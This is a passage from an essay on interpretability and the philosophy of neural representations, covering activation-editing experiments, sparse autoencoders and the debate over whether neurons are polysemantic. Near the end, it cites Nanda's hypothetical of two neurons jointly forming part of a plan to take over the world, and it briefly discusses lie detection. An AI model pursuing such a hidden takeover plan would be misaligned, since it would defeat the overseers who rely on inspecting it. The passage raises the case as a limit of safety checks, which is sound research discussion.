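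The first experiments used small networks that copied, reversed or rearranged lists of letters. When a letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, the replacement worked on average at least 97% of the time for every type of network and task. It worked badly when every letter had the same role, as expected for tasks that depend on order.

The team then studied the vector at the final full stop in seven language models, including Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. They trained a second network to rebuild each sentence from this vector. It rebuilt simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly from either the real vector or the one produced by the formula. For more complicated sentences, roles based on word order worked better than roles based on grammar, so the vector seems to encode mainly word order. These results are still a kind of read-out, because the second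 network was not part of the language model.

The strongest test used GPT-OSS, a model from OpenAI with public weights. The researchers gave it six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar, and replaced its activations with the formula's at every token and in all 25 layers. One task was to put past-tense sentences into the present, which requires matching each verb to its subject. For example, the verbs in "The important detective who recommended the astronauts recognized the tall detective" should become "recommends" and "recognizes", even though the plural "astronauts" comes just before the second verb. GPT-OSS did almost as well with the formula's activations as with its own on all six tasks, and the largest loss was 2.36%, in arithmetic.

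On these tasks the best roles were specific to the problem, such as "adjective of the object". The researchers chose them using their knowledge of grammar, which raises the same worry as Goedecke's mind-reader who knew German. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may contain more information than the model does. A formula with positions from both ends would fit a network that recorded only positions from the left, because training could remove the effect of the extra information. But adding roles did not always help, and in the experiments with letters, a scheme with 729 roles did worse than one with 21.

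### Moving "clever" from the poet to the spy

If the formula is right about the parts of a representation, it should be possible to edit one part and leave the others alone. For "The spy helped the clever poet", McCoy and colleagues made this change:

new vector = old vector − ("clever" as adjective of the object) + ("clever" as adjective of the subject)

Each pair of brackets stands for the formula's vector for that word in that role. GPT-OSS then responded as if it had read "The clever spy helped the poet". If the task is to make the sentence passive, the right answer changes from "The clever poet was helped by the spy" to "The poet was helped by the clever spy".

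The researchers tested 31 kinds of edit in GPT-OSS on 100 examples each, and the edits succeeded 90.3% of the time on average. When the task was to change past tense to present, moving an adjective worked 98.0% of the time, moving a relative clause 95.8% and moving a prepositional phrase 89.2%. Some of the relative clauses also needed a different verb form after the move. In "The doctors thanked the spy who helped the poet", for example, "helped" becomes "helps" in the present tense, but "help" if the clause is moved to the doctors. "Helped" is the same in the singular and plural, so the model apparently computed the new agreement from the edited activations.

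The edits might have changed only the order of the words. To check, the researchers used pairs of sentences like these:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

Moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from fifth place to eighth in both sentences, but the change in its grammatical role differs between them. If only word order mattered, an edit made for one sentence would also work on the other. In the present-tense task, edits for sentences like these worked every time on the matching sentence and never on the other. For some sentences with relative clauses, however, mismatched edits worked up to 61% of the time, so word order probably plays a part there.

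A network could also pass many of these tests with a separate code for every combination, such as one for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object", like a small Blockhead. To rule this out, the researchers withheld certain combinations while they fitted the formula. The fitting data might include "scientist" as an object but never as a subject. If the codes were unrelated, the formula would have no basis for representing the missing combination. At best, it could assign the leftover words to the leftover places at random, which would be right half the time for two words and one time in six for three.

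For almost all the networks, the formula did much better than this. In a check with two new combinations per problem, which the researchers used to tune the method, it succeeded on every example in all three grammar tasks but only 43% in arithmetic, below the 50% expected from guessing. These tests show that the model's activations combine words and roles in a regular way. The researchers withheld the combinations only from the formula, so the tests don't show whether the model itself can handle a word in a position where that word never appeared in its training.

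### What realists and instrumentalists can make of the formula

For realists, the formula looks a little like the inner language Jerry Fodor expected to find in brains, because it combines the same words and roles in new ways by a general rule. It also does more than predict outputs, since it specifies a change to every activation, and the changes usually work. Describing the nouns-only LSTM as copying the subject's number didn't show what to change inside it.

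Instrumentalists can accept all of this too, and point out that the formula is an idealisation. In one experiment, when the second network rebuilt complicated sentences from a middle layer of GPT-OSS, it was right 96% of the time with the formula's activations but only 71% of the time with the real ones.

McCoy and colleagues think the real activations contain the structure along with some noise, much as Dennett's frames contain bars and wrongly coloured dots. The second network had trained only on real activations, so it could have learned to rely on the structure only if it was there. That seems right, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that the roles exist only in the researchers' description. But the researchers do not claim that networks are exact symbol systems, or that they multiply word vectors by role vectors. Several other well-known schemes for combining words and roles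 are special cases of the formula, and the experiments cannot show which one a network uses. The results therefore fit Worrall's realism about structure better than Fodor's realism about inner sentences.

### Concepts used without being written

If someone asks Claude for the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, it may answer "red" without writing "Mars". The Free Press used this example to explain *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. In this paper, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for concepts that a model uses without writing them. They calculated how small changes in Claude's activations affect later outputs, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts. This gave them, for each token in Claude's vocabulary, a direction that on average makes Claude more likely to produce that token now or later. Only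 about 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. The researchers call this part of the activity a workspace, after a theory that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once.

Finding "Mars" in the workspace involved only reading the model's internal activity. The researchers also changed that activity, using the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answered "8", and "spider" appeared in the workspace although it wasn't in the text. When they swapped the measurements along the "spider" and "ant" directions, Claude answered "6". Across 50 prompts with a similar unwritten step, swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

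Claude seems to use the animal to find the number. Swapping the unwritten animals took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers. If the "ant" direction had contained some of the answer "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Some of these concepts can serve several purposes, like the belief about unplugged appliances held by Cummins's novice. Replacing the concept "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, the swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, including 42 of the 48 about countries but none of the 48 about numbers. The number swaps may have failed because Claude does simple arithmetic outside the workspace or because it represents small numbers along directions that the method misses. A set of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues includes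 an independent replication of some of the workspace findings on a model with public weights.

The workspace seems to record roles poorly. Gurnee and colleagues warn that seeing "spider", "legs" and "eight" in it does not reveal how the concepts fit together. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested this on three models with public weights, using sentences such as "the doctor treats the nurse" and "the nurse treats the doctor". A probe could tell who did what 98% to 99% of the time from the full vector at the end of the sentence, but only 57% to 59% of the time from the workspace part of that vector, slightly worse than from a random part of the same size.

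Despite these high scores, probes trained on two pairs of people, such as doctors and nurses, did worse than chance on a third pair, even with the full vector. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to the set-up of the test. Transfer may also be poor because, in the formula for words in roles, the difference between "doctor as agent" and "doctor as patient" depends on the vector for "doctor". A direction learned from doctors therefore need not work for drivers.

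Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change who did what by pushing activations along a role direction. This had no more effect than pushing along the direction for a person who was not in the sentence. However, when they tested their editing method by replacing "doctor" with "nurse", the answers hardly changed, so their edits may have been too weak to change anything.

### Stimulating neurons

Neuroscientists were changing neural activity long before language models existed. In 1990, Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome reported an experiment with monkeys that had learned to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving when many of the dots moved at random. In area V5/MT, neurons that respond most strongly to the same direction of motion lie close together. The researchers stimulated small clusters of these neurons with a weak electric current while the monkeys watched the dots.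 The monkeys then tended to choose the direction that the stimulated neurons respond to most strongly, as if more of the dots had been moving that way.

The stimulation experiment is direct evidence that activity in V5/MT affects how a monkey judges motion. Decoding could not have shown this, and it can make V1 look more important for motion than V5/MT.

An electrode affects many neurons near its tip, including ones the researchers have not recorded. Robinson and colleagues (2020) targeted neurons more selectively. In mice that had learned to find a reward at one place in a virtual environment, they recorded hippocampal neurons that fire when a mouse is at a particular place. They then used light to activate a small number of the neurons that normally fired at the reward's location. Doing this when the mice were elsewhere made them more likely to lick for the reward. This fits Harding's idea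 of misrepresentation well, since the neurons were active in the wrong place and the mice acted as if they had reached the reward.

An fMRI scanner records brain activity but cannot change it, so the evidence from Frankland and Greene's areas for agents and patients comes only from recordings. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the brain might also combine words and roles as their formula does, but say it would take studies of brain recordings to find out.

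### When an edit works for the wrong reason

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed that an edit can change a model's behaviour through a pathway that the model does not normally use. In an invented example, a layer has two units. One is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but it has no effect on later layers. The other would make the network output "are" if it rose to 1, but it stays at 0 for every ordinary sentence. Some other part of the network normally determines the verb.

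A researcher who searches this layer for a direction that controls the verb might find (0.71, 0.71), which combines the two units. Plural sentences have the vector (1, 0) and measure 0.71 along it. Singular ones have the vector (−1, 0) and measure −0.71. To give a singular sentence the plural measurement, the researcher adds 1.42 times the direction:

(−1, 0) + 1.42 × (0.71, 0.71) ≈ (0, 1)

The edit changes the unit that was always at 0 to 1, and the network outputs "are". The direction predicts the subject's number, and editing it changes the verb, but the network never used that direction. The researcher could discover this by testing the two units separately. Changing the unit that tracks the subject has no effect, and the unit that affects the verb never varies with the subject.

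Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in GPT-2, an older language model. Critics, including Zhengxuan Wu and Atticus Geiger, replied that the team's definition would also count some good explanations as illusions, and that its examples depended heavily on how the team had trained and tested the directions. Both sides' arguments give researchers reason to be careful with directions they chose because editing them changed the output.

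McCoy and colleagues' edits are less vulnerable, because they fitted their formula only to match the model's activations and tested the edits afterwards. Gurnee and colleagues chose directions for their effect on what Claude says, but they also made a new vector for each unwritten concept by averaging Claude's activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways. They then split this vector into parts inside and outside the workspace. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, although it typically made up only 10% to 15% of the vector's variation. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28%, and this fell to 6% when they held the concept's workspace values constant. So the part that changes the answer is also present when Claude processes the concept normally, unlike the silent unit in the example.

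### Is the feature necessary?

Copying a plural state into a singular sentence can show that the state is enough to change the verb. To find out whether the state is also necessary, researchers remove it. The answer can depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. When they asked what language a passage was in, Claude answered "French", and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Claude therefore uses the workspace state to answer questions about the language but doesn't rely on it to write in the right language.

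Removing the ten most active workspace directions at each token had similarly uneven effects. At its strongest, the removal reduced Claude's accuracy on problems with an unwritten step almost to zero, but it hardly affected its answers to multiple-choice questions or its judgements of whether a text was positive or negative. If correct grammar depends on features, many of those features are probably outside the workspace.

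Dawlah and colleagues also removed ten directions, and found role-specific damage in only one of their three models. When they did this at the noun's position in the largest Gemma model, its accuracy about who did what fell from 99% to 74%, but it still answered a comparison question about the same people correctly 92% of the time. Removing ten random directions did almost no role-specific damage. In the smaller Gemma model, removing the directions at the same position worsened the answers to both questions, so the result is little evidence about roles in particular. The largest model was also the only one trained to follow instructions, so its different result could come from its training, its size or both.

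These experiments removed ten directions at a time, so they do not show that any single one was necessary. Removing directions one at a time can miss ones that the network uses. Suppose two directions both indicate whether the subject is singular or plural, and a network outputs "are" when activity along either is high. Its verbs would stay correct if a researcher removed only one of them. The researcher might then conclude that the network needed neither, although removing both would cause errors.

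Information about roles may also be in several places. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the vector for the word they wanted to change, they could usually still replace that word with another. But their attempts to move a word into a different role became much less successful, because the vectors for later words in GPT-OSS also contain information about the role.

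## Evidence from breaking activity into parts

McCoy and colleagues chose which words and roles to look for before they moved "clever" from the poet to the spy, and a probe needs labels before training starts. Both methods can miss states nobody has thought of, so other researchers try to break a network's activity into units first and label them afterwards. If one set of units fits a network much better than any other, that supports realism about features, but if many different sets fit equally well, the units may depend more on the method than on the network.

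### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The obvious parts to try are neurons, here meaning the single units inside an MLP. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1, a Google image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

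Polysemantic neurons would be unsurprising if the network represented each concept with a pattern across many neurons, which *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls distributed coding. The alternative is local coding, in which each concept has its own neuron. Superposition is a kind of distributed coding in which the network stores more features than it has neurons.

In an invented example, a layer with two units has to record three features, and gives them directions that point to the corners of a triangle:

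- Korean text: (1, 0)
- chess: (−0.5, 0.87)
- tax law: (−0.5, −0.87)

If a text is in Korean and is not about chess or tax, the vector is (1, 0). It measures 1 along the Korean direction and −0.5 along each of the others, and later units that replace negative values with zero will remove the −0.5s. If the text is in Korean and about chess, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), which measures only 0.5 along each of the Korean and chess directions. If all three features are present, the vectors cancel out and the layer records nothing. The scheme therefore works only for features that rarely occur together. If each feature appears independently in 1% of texts, two or more will appear together in about 3 texts out of 10,000.

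In a larger layer of 4,000 units, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so they hardly interfere with each other, and the layer can hold far more than 4,000 such directions. Each unit, examined on its own, would respond to a mixture of things.

But a polysemantic neuron does not establish superposition, as the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose two units record "plural" along (0.6, 0.8) and "past tense" along (0.8, −0.6). Both units respond to both features, but there is no superposition, because the directions are at right angles and there are as many units as features. The post adds that a network might represent features nonlinearly, or compose its representations without using separate features.

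### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does use superposition, researchers have to work out its directions from the activations. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, with which Anthropic found the Golden Gate Bridge direction. In its basic form, it rebuilds a network's activations by computing

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here x is the activation vector and f is a longer list of numbers, often many times longer. Each row of Wₑ measures x along one direction. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so an entry in f is either positive or inactive. Each column of W_d is the direction that an entry adds to the rebuilt vector x̂, and bₑ and b_d are constants. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small:

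loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises activity, which leads the autoencoder to rebuild each vector from a few active entries. The researcher chooses λ to balance the two terms.

For the layer that records Korean, chess and tax law, a successful autoencoder would have three entries. Given the vector (−1, 1.74), it would measure −1 for Korean, 2 for chess and −1 for tax, then set the negative values to 0, so f would be (0, 2, 0). Multiplying the chess direction by 2 gives back the original vector. With λ at 0.2, the loss would be 0.4. If the chess entry were 1.9, the loss would be 0.39, because the penalty would fall by 0.02 and the error would add only 0.01. So the penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of the features it finds. Some later designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only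 a fixed number of the largest entries.

The autoencoder's entries come without labels, so researchers or other language models look at the texts on which an entry is most active and guess what those texts have in common. Anthropic's largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million entries.

An earlier form of the method comes from neuroscience. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to rebuild small patches of nature photographs as weighted sums of learned patterns. Their loss also combined an error term with a penalty on activity, but their model searched for the best weights for each patch instead of computing them in one step. The learned patterns were mostly short stripes and edges, each at a particular place, angle and scale. They looked much like the patterns that excite simple cells in the primary visual cortex.

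Olshausen and Field could compare their patterns with recordings that physiologists had made for other reasons. Researchers who run an autoencoder on a language model seldom have such an independent check. Even in vision, the reason for the match was uncertain. In 1997, Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski obtained edge-like patterns by looking for statistically independent components, so the brain could have similar cells without minimising Olshausen and Field's loss.

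### The strong feature hypothesis

Autoencoders rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions. Lewis Smith distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. The weak version is that networks represent some or many features this way, and the directions for refusal and for the Golden Gate Bridge are good evidence for it. The strong version is that networks represent all or nearly all the features they use as directions.

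Even the strong version does not imply that people could understand the features. Smith gives the example of a program that counts how many times it has repeated a step. The count is a valid variable, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so a researcher who looked only at those would struggle to label it. Smith's "strong feature hypothesis" adds the assumption that every direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If this were true, a long enough list of labelled directions would completely describe the network.

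Smith doubts that the world divides neatly into single meanings. "Dog" looks like a simple concept, but it could also be a combination of breeds, and it isn't obvious whether a network should have one direction for "greyhound" or several that combine. He also found that an entry's role can depend on which texts one examines. He used autoencoders to study how small models called Pythia handle relative clauses, and several entries seemed to carry the grammatical number of a noun. But judging by the texts that activated these entries most, many of them appeared to mean something more specific. Both labels could be right, one for what the entry does in relative clauses and the other for what activates it most.

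Smith's 2024 essay suggested that the hypothesis could be wrong. In 2025, he thought he should have said that it is wrong. His main reason resembles the regress about moving a knight. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature comes to stand for the concept, and adding another feature only postpones the problem. He still thinks autoencoders are useful for exploring a model.

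The regress is a strong objection to the idea that features could explain everything a model understands, but it leaves open whether the model's intermediate results are all directions. Structures that take up several dimensions are better evidence on that question. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and Claude represents its place in a line of text with a six-dimensional helix. Describing the circle as a collection of directions, one for each day, leaves out the order of the days, which a model can use to work out which day comes two days after Monday.

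### Six entries or nine

Smith gives an example of how an autoencoder could misdescribe a network even if the network did use directions. The network's inputs are red, blue and green circles, triangles and squares. It represents each object by adding a direction for its colour to a direction for its shape, so it uses six directions in total. A large enough autoencoder could instead learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape.

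The loss favours nine. Suppose the six directions all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A red triangle is then the vector red + triangle, whose length is √2, or about 1.41. The two autoencoders rebuild it as follows:

| | Active entries for a red triangle | Error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six entries | "red" at 1, "triangle" at 1 | 0 | 2λ |
| Nine entries | "red triangle" at 1.41 | 0 | 1.41λ |

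Both lists rebuild every object perfectly, but the nine-entry list has a smaller penalty, so training will tend to produce it if there is room for nine entries. A researcher who then labelled the entries would report that the network has a "red triangle" feature.

The two lists would differ on a new object. If the training data had no green squares, the larger list would have only eight entries, and even the best combination of them would leave a third of the green square's squared length unaccounted for. The six-entry list would rebuild it perfectly from "green" and "square". McCoy and colleagues withheld some combinations of words and roles for the same reason. Smith compares the longer list to Funes, a character in a story by Jorge Luis Borges, who remembers everything and gives each number its own name instead of using a number system.

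The same mistake can occur in many parts of grammar. If a model represents a plural noun by adding a "plural" direction to the noun's direction, an autoencoder could reduce the penalty by learning a separate entry for "keys". A general "plural" entry would then stay inactive for "keys" but respond to less common nouns. A researcher might conclude that the model's representation of plurals had strange exceptions, when the exceptions came from the autoencoder.

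Researchers have seen entries divide in real models, which they call feature splitting. When Anthropic enlarged an autoencoder in 2023, a single entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, was replaced by three narrower ones. Splitting is not necessarily a mistake, since a larger autoencoder might be picking up distinctions that the model uses. But Leo Gao of OpenAI noted that a wide enough autoencoder could simply learn an entry for each input, which would reconstruct all the activity without explaining it.

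In 2025, Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues asked whether autoencoders find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. First they moved entries from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some improved the rebuilt activations, so the smaller list had been incomplete. Others could only replace entries already in the smaller autoencoder.

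They then trained a second autoencoder on the first one's directions to see whether the entries had parts, and many did. An entry for Einstein, for instance, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Small autoencoders therefore miss features, while large ones contain combinations, and no size in between is clearly right. The second test has a weakness, though, because it also uses a sparse autoencoder. If the method can combine "red" and "triangle" into "red triangle", it may also divide things in ways that the model does not.

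Some researchers respond by placing features on a spectrum. At one end, an entry memorises a single input. In the middle, it covers a group of inputs that the network handles alike, and at the other end it corresponds to a variable in the network's procedure. With the cubes and eggs, an enormous autoencoder might find every picture, a smaller one the four kinds of object, and a still smaller one colour and shape.

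On this view, descriptions in the middle of the spectrum are useful even when they don't match the network's procedure. If a network treats all blue eggs alike, engineers can test a few blue eggs instead of thousands. A list of memorised cases can even be the true description, since a model can give a celebrity's date of birth only if it has memorised it. But this gives realists less than they want, because engineers can use a list of cases to predict how a network will treat familiar inputs without learning how it will treat new combinations.

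### Same model, different lists

A more direct test of whether the parts belong to the network is to break up the same activity twice. An autoencoder's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the seed. In one case, where each autoencoder had about 131,000 entries and was trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred from one seed to another.

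Paulo and Belrose found similar variation across three language models and several autoencoder designs. Older designs with an activity penalty were more consistent than those that keep a fixed number of entries. They concluded that an autoencoder's features are a way of dividing up the activity that is useful in practice, rather than a list of what the model truly uses. This view is close to instrumentalism, though it needn't apply to the 30% of features that recur.

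Even with low recurrence, the autoencoders may have found something stable. Suppose the network represents the days of the week as a circle in a plane. One autoencoder might learn directions at 0°, 120° and 240° in that plane, and another might learn directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each direction is at least 60° from every direction in the other set, so a researcher who compared single features would find no matches. But both sets span the plane the network uses, so comparing planes would show a perfect match.

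This is one reason to look for small subspaces instead of single directions. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, the chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a method that finds such subspaces without labels. In vision models, it represents a rabbit with a few dimensions, and the ears and the face lie in different places within them. For a video of a walking wolf, the activity within one subspace moves along with the animal. If such subspaces recur much more reliably than directions do, realists could accept them as the network's parts and treat the directions within them as arbitrary axes.

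Feature labels can also mislead. *The Story So Far*, a 2026 summary of the field on Astral Codex Ten, reports that features that seemed precise turned out to be much vaguer when researchers examined them more closely. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection. Autoencoders also find features with plausible labels in untrained networks. For tasks such as lie detection, they generally did no better than simpler methods, and by 2026 some researchers had gone back to studying neurons.

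### "Neural networks are already clean"

Nick Cammarata, who helped make the cat-and-car neuron famous and now works at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that he had misread it. He and much of the field had concluded from polysemantic neurons that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He now thinks this impression came mostly from poor tools, badly trained networks and a tendency to describe neurons with nouns.

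He now thinks the neuron detects V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. The neuron does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

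An earlier LessWrong explanation, *what are polysemantic neurons*, described the right test for such a claim. If a neuron detected sleekness, it should also respond to snakes and ferrets. The explanation reported that neurons like this one had failed the test and responded only to cats and cars. This neuron's responses to the pool table and the bullet train contradict that. They also support the new label, since nobody would have predicted them from "cats and cars". On 30 October, however, Cammarata revised his essay to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. Testing it on a flat-faced cat or a car seen from the side would help show how much its response depends on the shape.

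Superposition also predicts that a smaller network should combine more unrelated things in each neuron, because it has less room. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that this did not happen. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, where a larger one has several for different kinds of car. He had originally found almost no interpretable neurons in the network's last layer, but after he changed the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, he judged 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret. This is good evidence that poor training caused much of the difficulty in interpreting InceptionV1's neurons, though it rests on his own judgement.

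Cammarata also withdrew the main example of a superposition circuit. The 2020 article showed a car feature that seemed to be stored across neurons for dogs for later use. According to Cammarata, nothing later in the network reads that combination of neurons, and he knows of no other published example of such a circuit. Probes have the same problem, because a researcher may be able to read information from a network that the network itself does not use.

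Most of what remains is what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron grows offshoots during training, as a branch does. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", base64 strings and some Bengali, which seemed unrelated. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Cammarata's discovery that the strings encoded words containing "pr" and that the Bengali was also connected to "pr". The network could have learned "cHJ" as another spelling of "pr" without decoding anything, because "pr" followed by a lower-case letter always becomes "cHJ" at the start of a base64 string.

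### How many neurons have one meaning?

In 2023, while at OpenAI, Cammarata started a project that used a language model to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% were interpretable. The Hindustan Times reports that, working with newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, but the figure could change much more depending on how people or tools decide what counts as one meaning.

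Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a more recent model, have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, and both sides can be strong in many current models because their units multiply two sums. About another 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. If a neuron does one thing when its activation is positive and something unrelated when it is negative, both its poles can still count as clean. The 90% figure therefore describes a different unit in a different model from the 1.7% figure, and Mowshowitz rightly warns against comparing them directly. Cammarata himself says that the number depends on the threshold chosen for weak activations, and that he would not put much weight on a single score.

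*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper published in November, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts on each token, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They also grouped each neuron's activity by the other components that drive it and respond to it. Most neurons had only one group, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect, though the researchers acknowledge that some are genuinely polysemantic.

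The result looks less tidy across a range of models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%:

| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons needed | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest (270 million weights) | 37.9% | about 14,000 |
| Largest (27 billion weights) | 21.5% | about 286,000 |

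Larger models need a smaller share of neurons but a larger number. At five seconds a label, reading the labels for a single token in the largest model would take almost 400 hours. Tigges and colleagues had also left untouched one expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert in the count, the share of active neurons that their rule kept rose from about 8% to about 18%.

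Neurons may also look more coherent if researchers consider what they do instead of what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Bible. The answers are the program John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This does not show that each neuron has only one meaning, because a neuron could contribute one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another.

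### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but said it didn't significantly change the big picture of the field. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Nanda thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

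His objection fits some examples better than others. "V shape" is a short description that rules out other inputs and correctly predicts responses to new ones. "Iy, diy and do it yourself" is harder to generalize from. Someone who knew only that the neuron detects "iy" would not expect it to respond to "do it yourself", and someone who knew the whole list would have little idea what else belongs on it. Explaining how these seemingly unrelated responses came to share a neuron does not give them a single meaning. Cammarata can reply that this still differs from superposition, under which the network could just as well have grouped "iy" with snails. They could agree about what this neuron does and disagree only about whether to call it clean.

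Nanda also worries about completeness. He argues that it may be possible to make sense of some of what each neuron does, but hard to guarantee that nothing is missing. In a fanciful example, a neuron for pointed objects is harmless alone but forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Such combinations are hard to rule out. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and a correct label for each neuron does not show what later layers do with a particular pair. The small share of poles in Qwen3-32B that Cammarata does not yet understand still amounts to roughly 65,000 to 130,000.

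This objection matters most to anyone who wants a guarantee of safety. It matters less for realism, because a neuron can be a real part of a network even if nobody has listed all its effects. Neurons also have an advantage over an autoencoder's directions, which may differ between two researchers who study the same model. Each neuron has its own nonlinear step, so both researchers will always find the same neurons, even if they disagree about the labels.

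However, neurons may not be the right units everywhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the vectors that pass from layer to layer, but not in the MLPs. Those vectors have to carry the results of many layers in limited space, so compression is more necessary there. Using superposition in the MLPs as well would create too much interference, and Linsefors thinks correcting the resulting errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. If this is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons while autoencoders remain useful for the vectors between layers, where no single coordinate is special.

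### Does a label make a factor real?

Leif Weatherby, Tyler Shoemaker and Ben Recht argue that labelling a statistical factor makes it seem real. They compare features in language models to g, the factor that some psychologists call general intelligence. Their criticism applies regardless of where the parts come from.

In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He proposed that a single general ability contributed to all their results. Factor analysis, the statistical method that grew out of his work, accounts for many test scores with a few underlying numbers, much as an autoencoder accounts for many activations with a few entries. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern could arise without any general ability.

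Suppose people have 100 small, independent abilities, and each test draws equally on a random 50 of them. Two tests will share about 25 abilities, so their scores will have a correlation of about 25/50, or 0.5. A psychologist who analysed the scores would find a strong general factor, although nothing in anyone's head corresponds to it. Louis Thurstone showed that a different choice of axes could describe test scores with several separate abilities instead of one. The data did not determine which description was right, but calling the largest factor "intelligence" made the single-factor description seem like a discovery.

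The same criticism applies to autoencoders. A description with six entries and one with nine can both fit the activity, and the sparsity penalty, rather than the network, determines which one the autoencoder produces. When an entry is then given a label such as "deception", people attach to it everything they already associate with the word.

The best reply is that interpretability researchers can intervene on the factors they find, whereas a psychologist can't directly raise a child's g (general intelligence) and see whether every test score improves. Researchers changed Claude's answers by editing its directions for the Golden Gate Bridge and for "spider", which would not have worked if those factors had existed only in the researchers' labels.

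But the reply does not fully answer the comparison. If someone could raise all 100 of Thomson's small abilities at once, every test score would rise, as if general intelligence had increased. Editing along a direction might likewise change a hundred separate states that happen to push the output the same way. This would prove that the direction has an effect, but not that it functions as one thing in the network. To test that, a researcher could change parts of the direction separately and check whether later units respond to the combination or only to its parts. Cammarata's discovery that nothing reads the supposed car feature is an example of this kind of check.

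### Can one feature have a meaning by itself?

Labelled features also seem to bear on holism, the view that what a state means depends on its relations to many or all other states in the system. W. V. Quine defended a well-known version for human language and belief. A holist would say that nothing could mean "plural" in a system that had no nouns, verbs or other grammatical numbers to contrast it with. If researchers can use an autoencoder to find a direction, label it "plural" and edit it alone, that might seem to refute holism.

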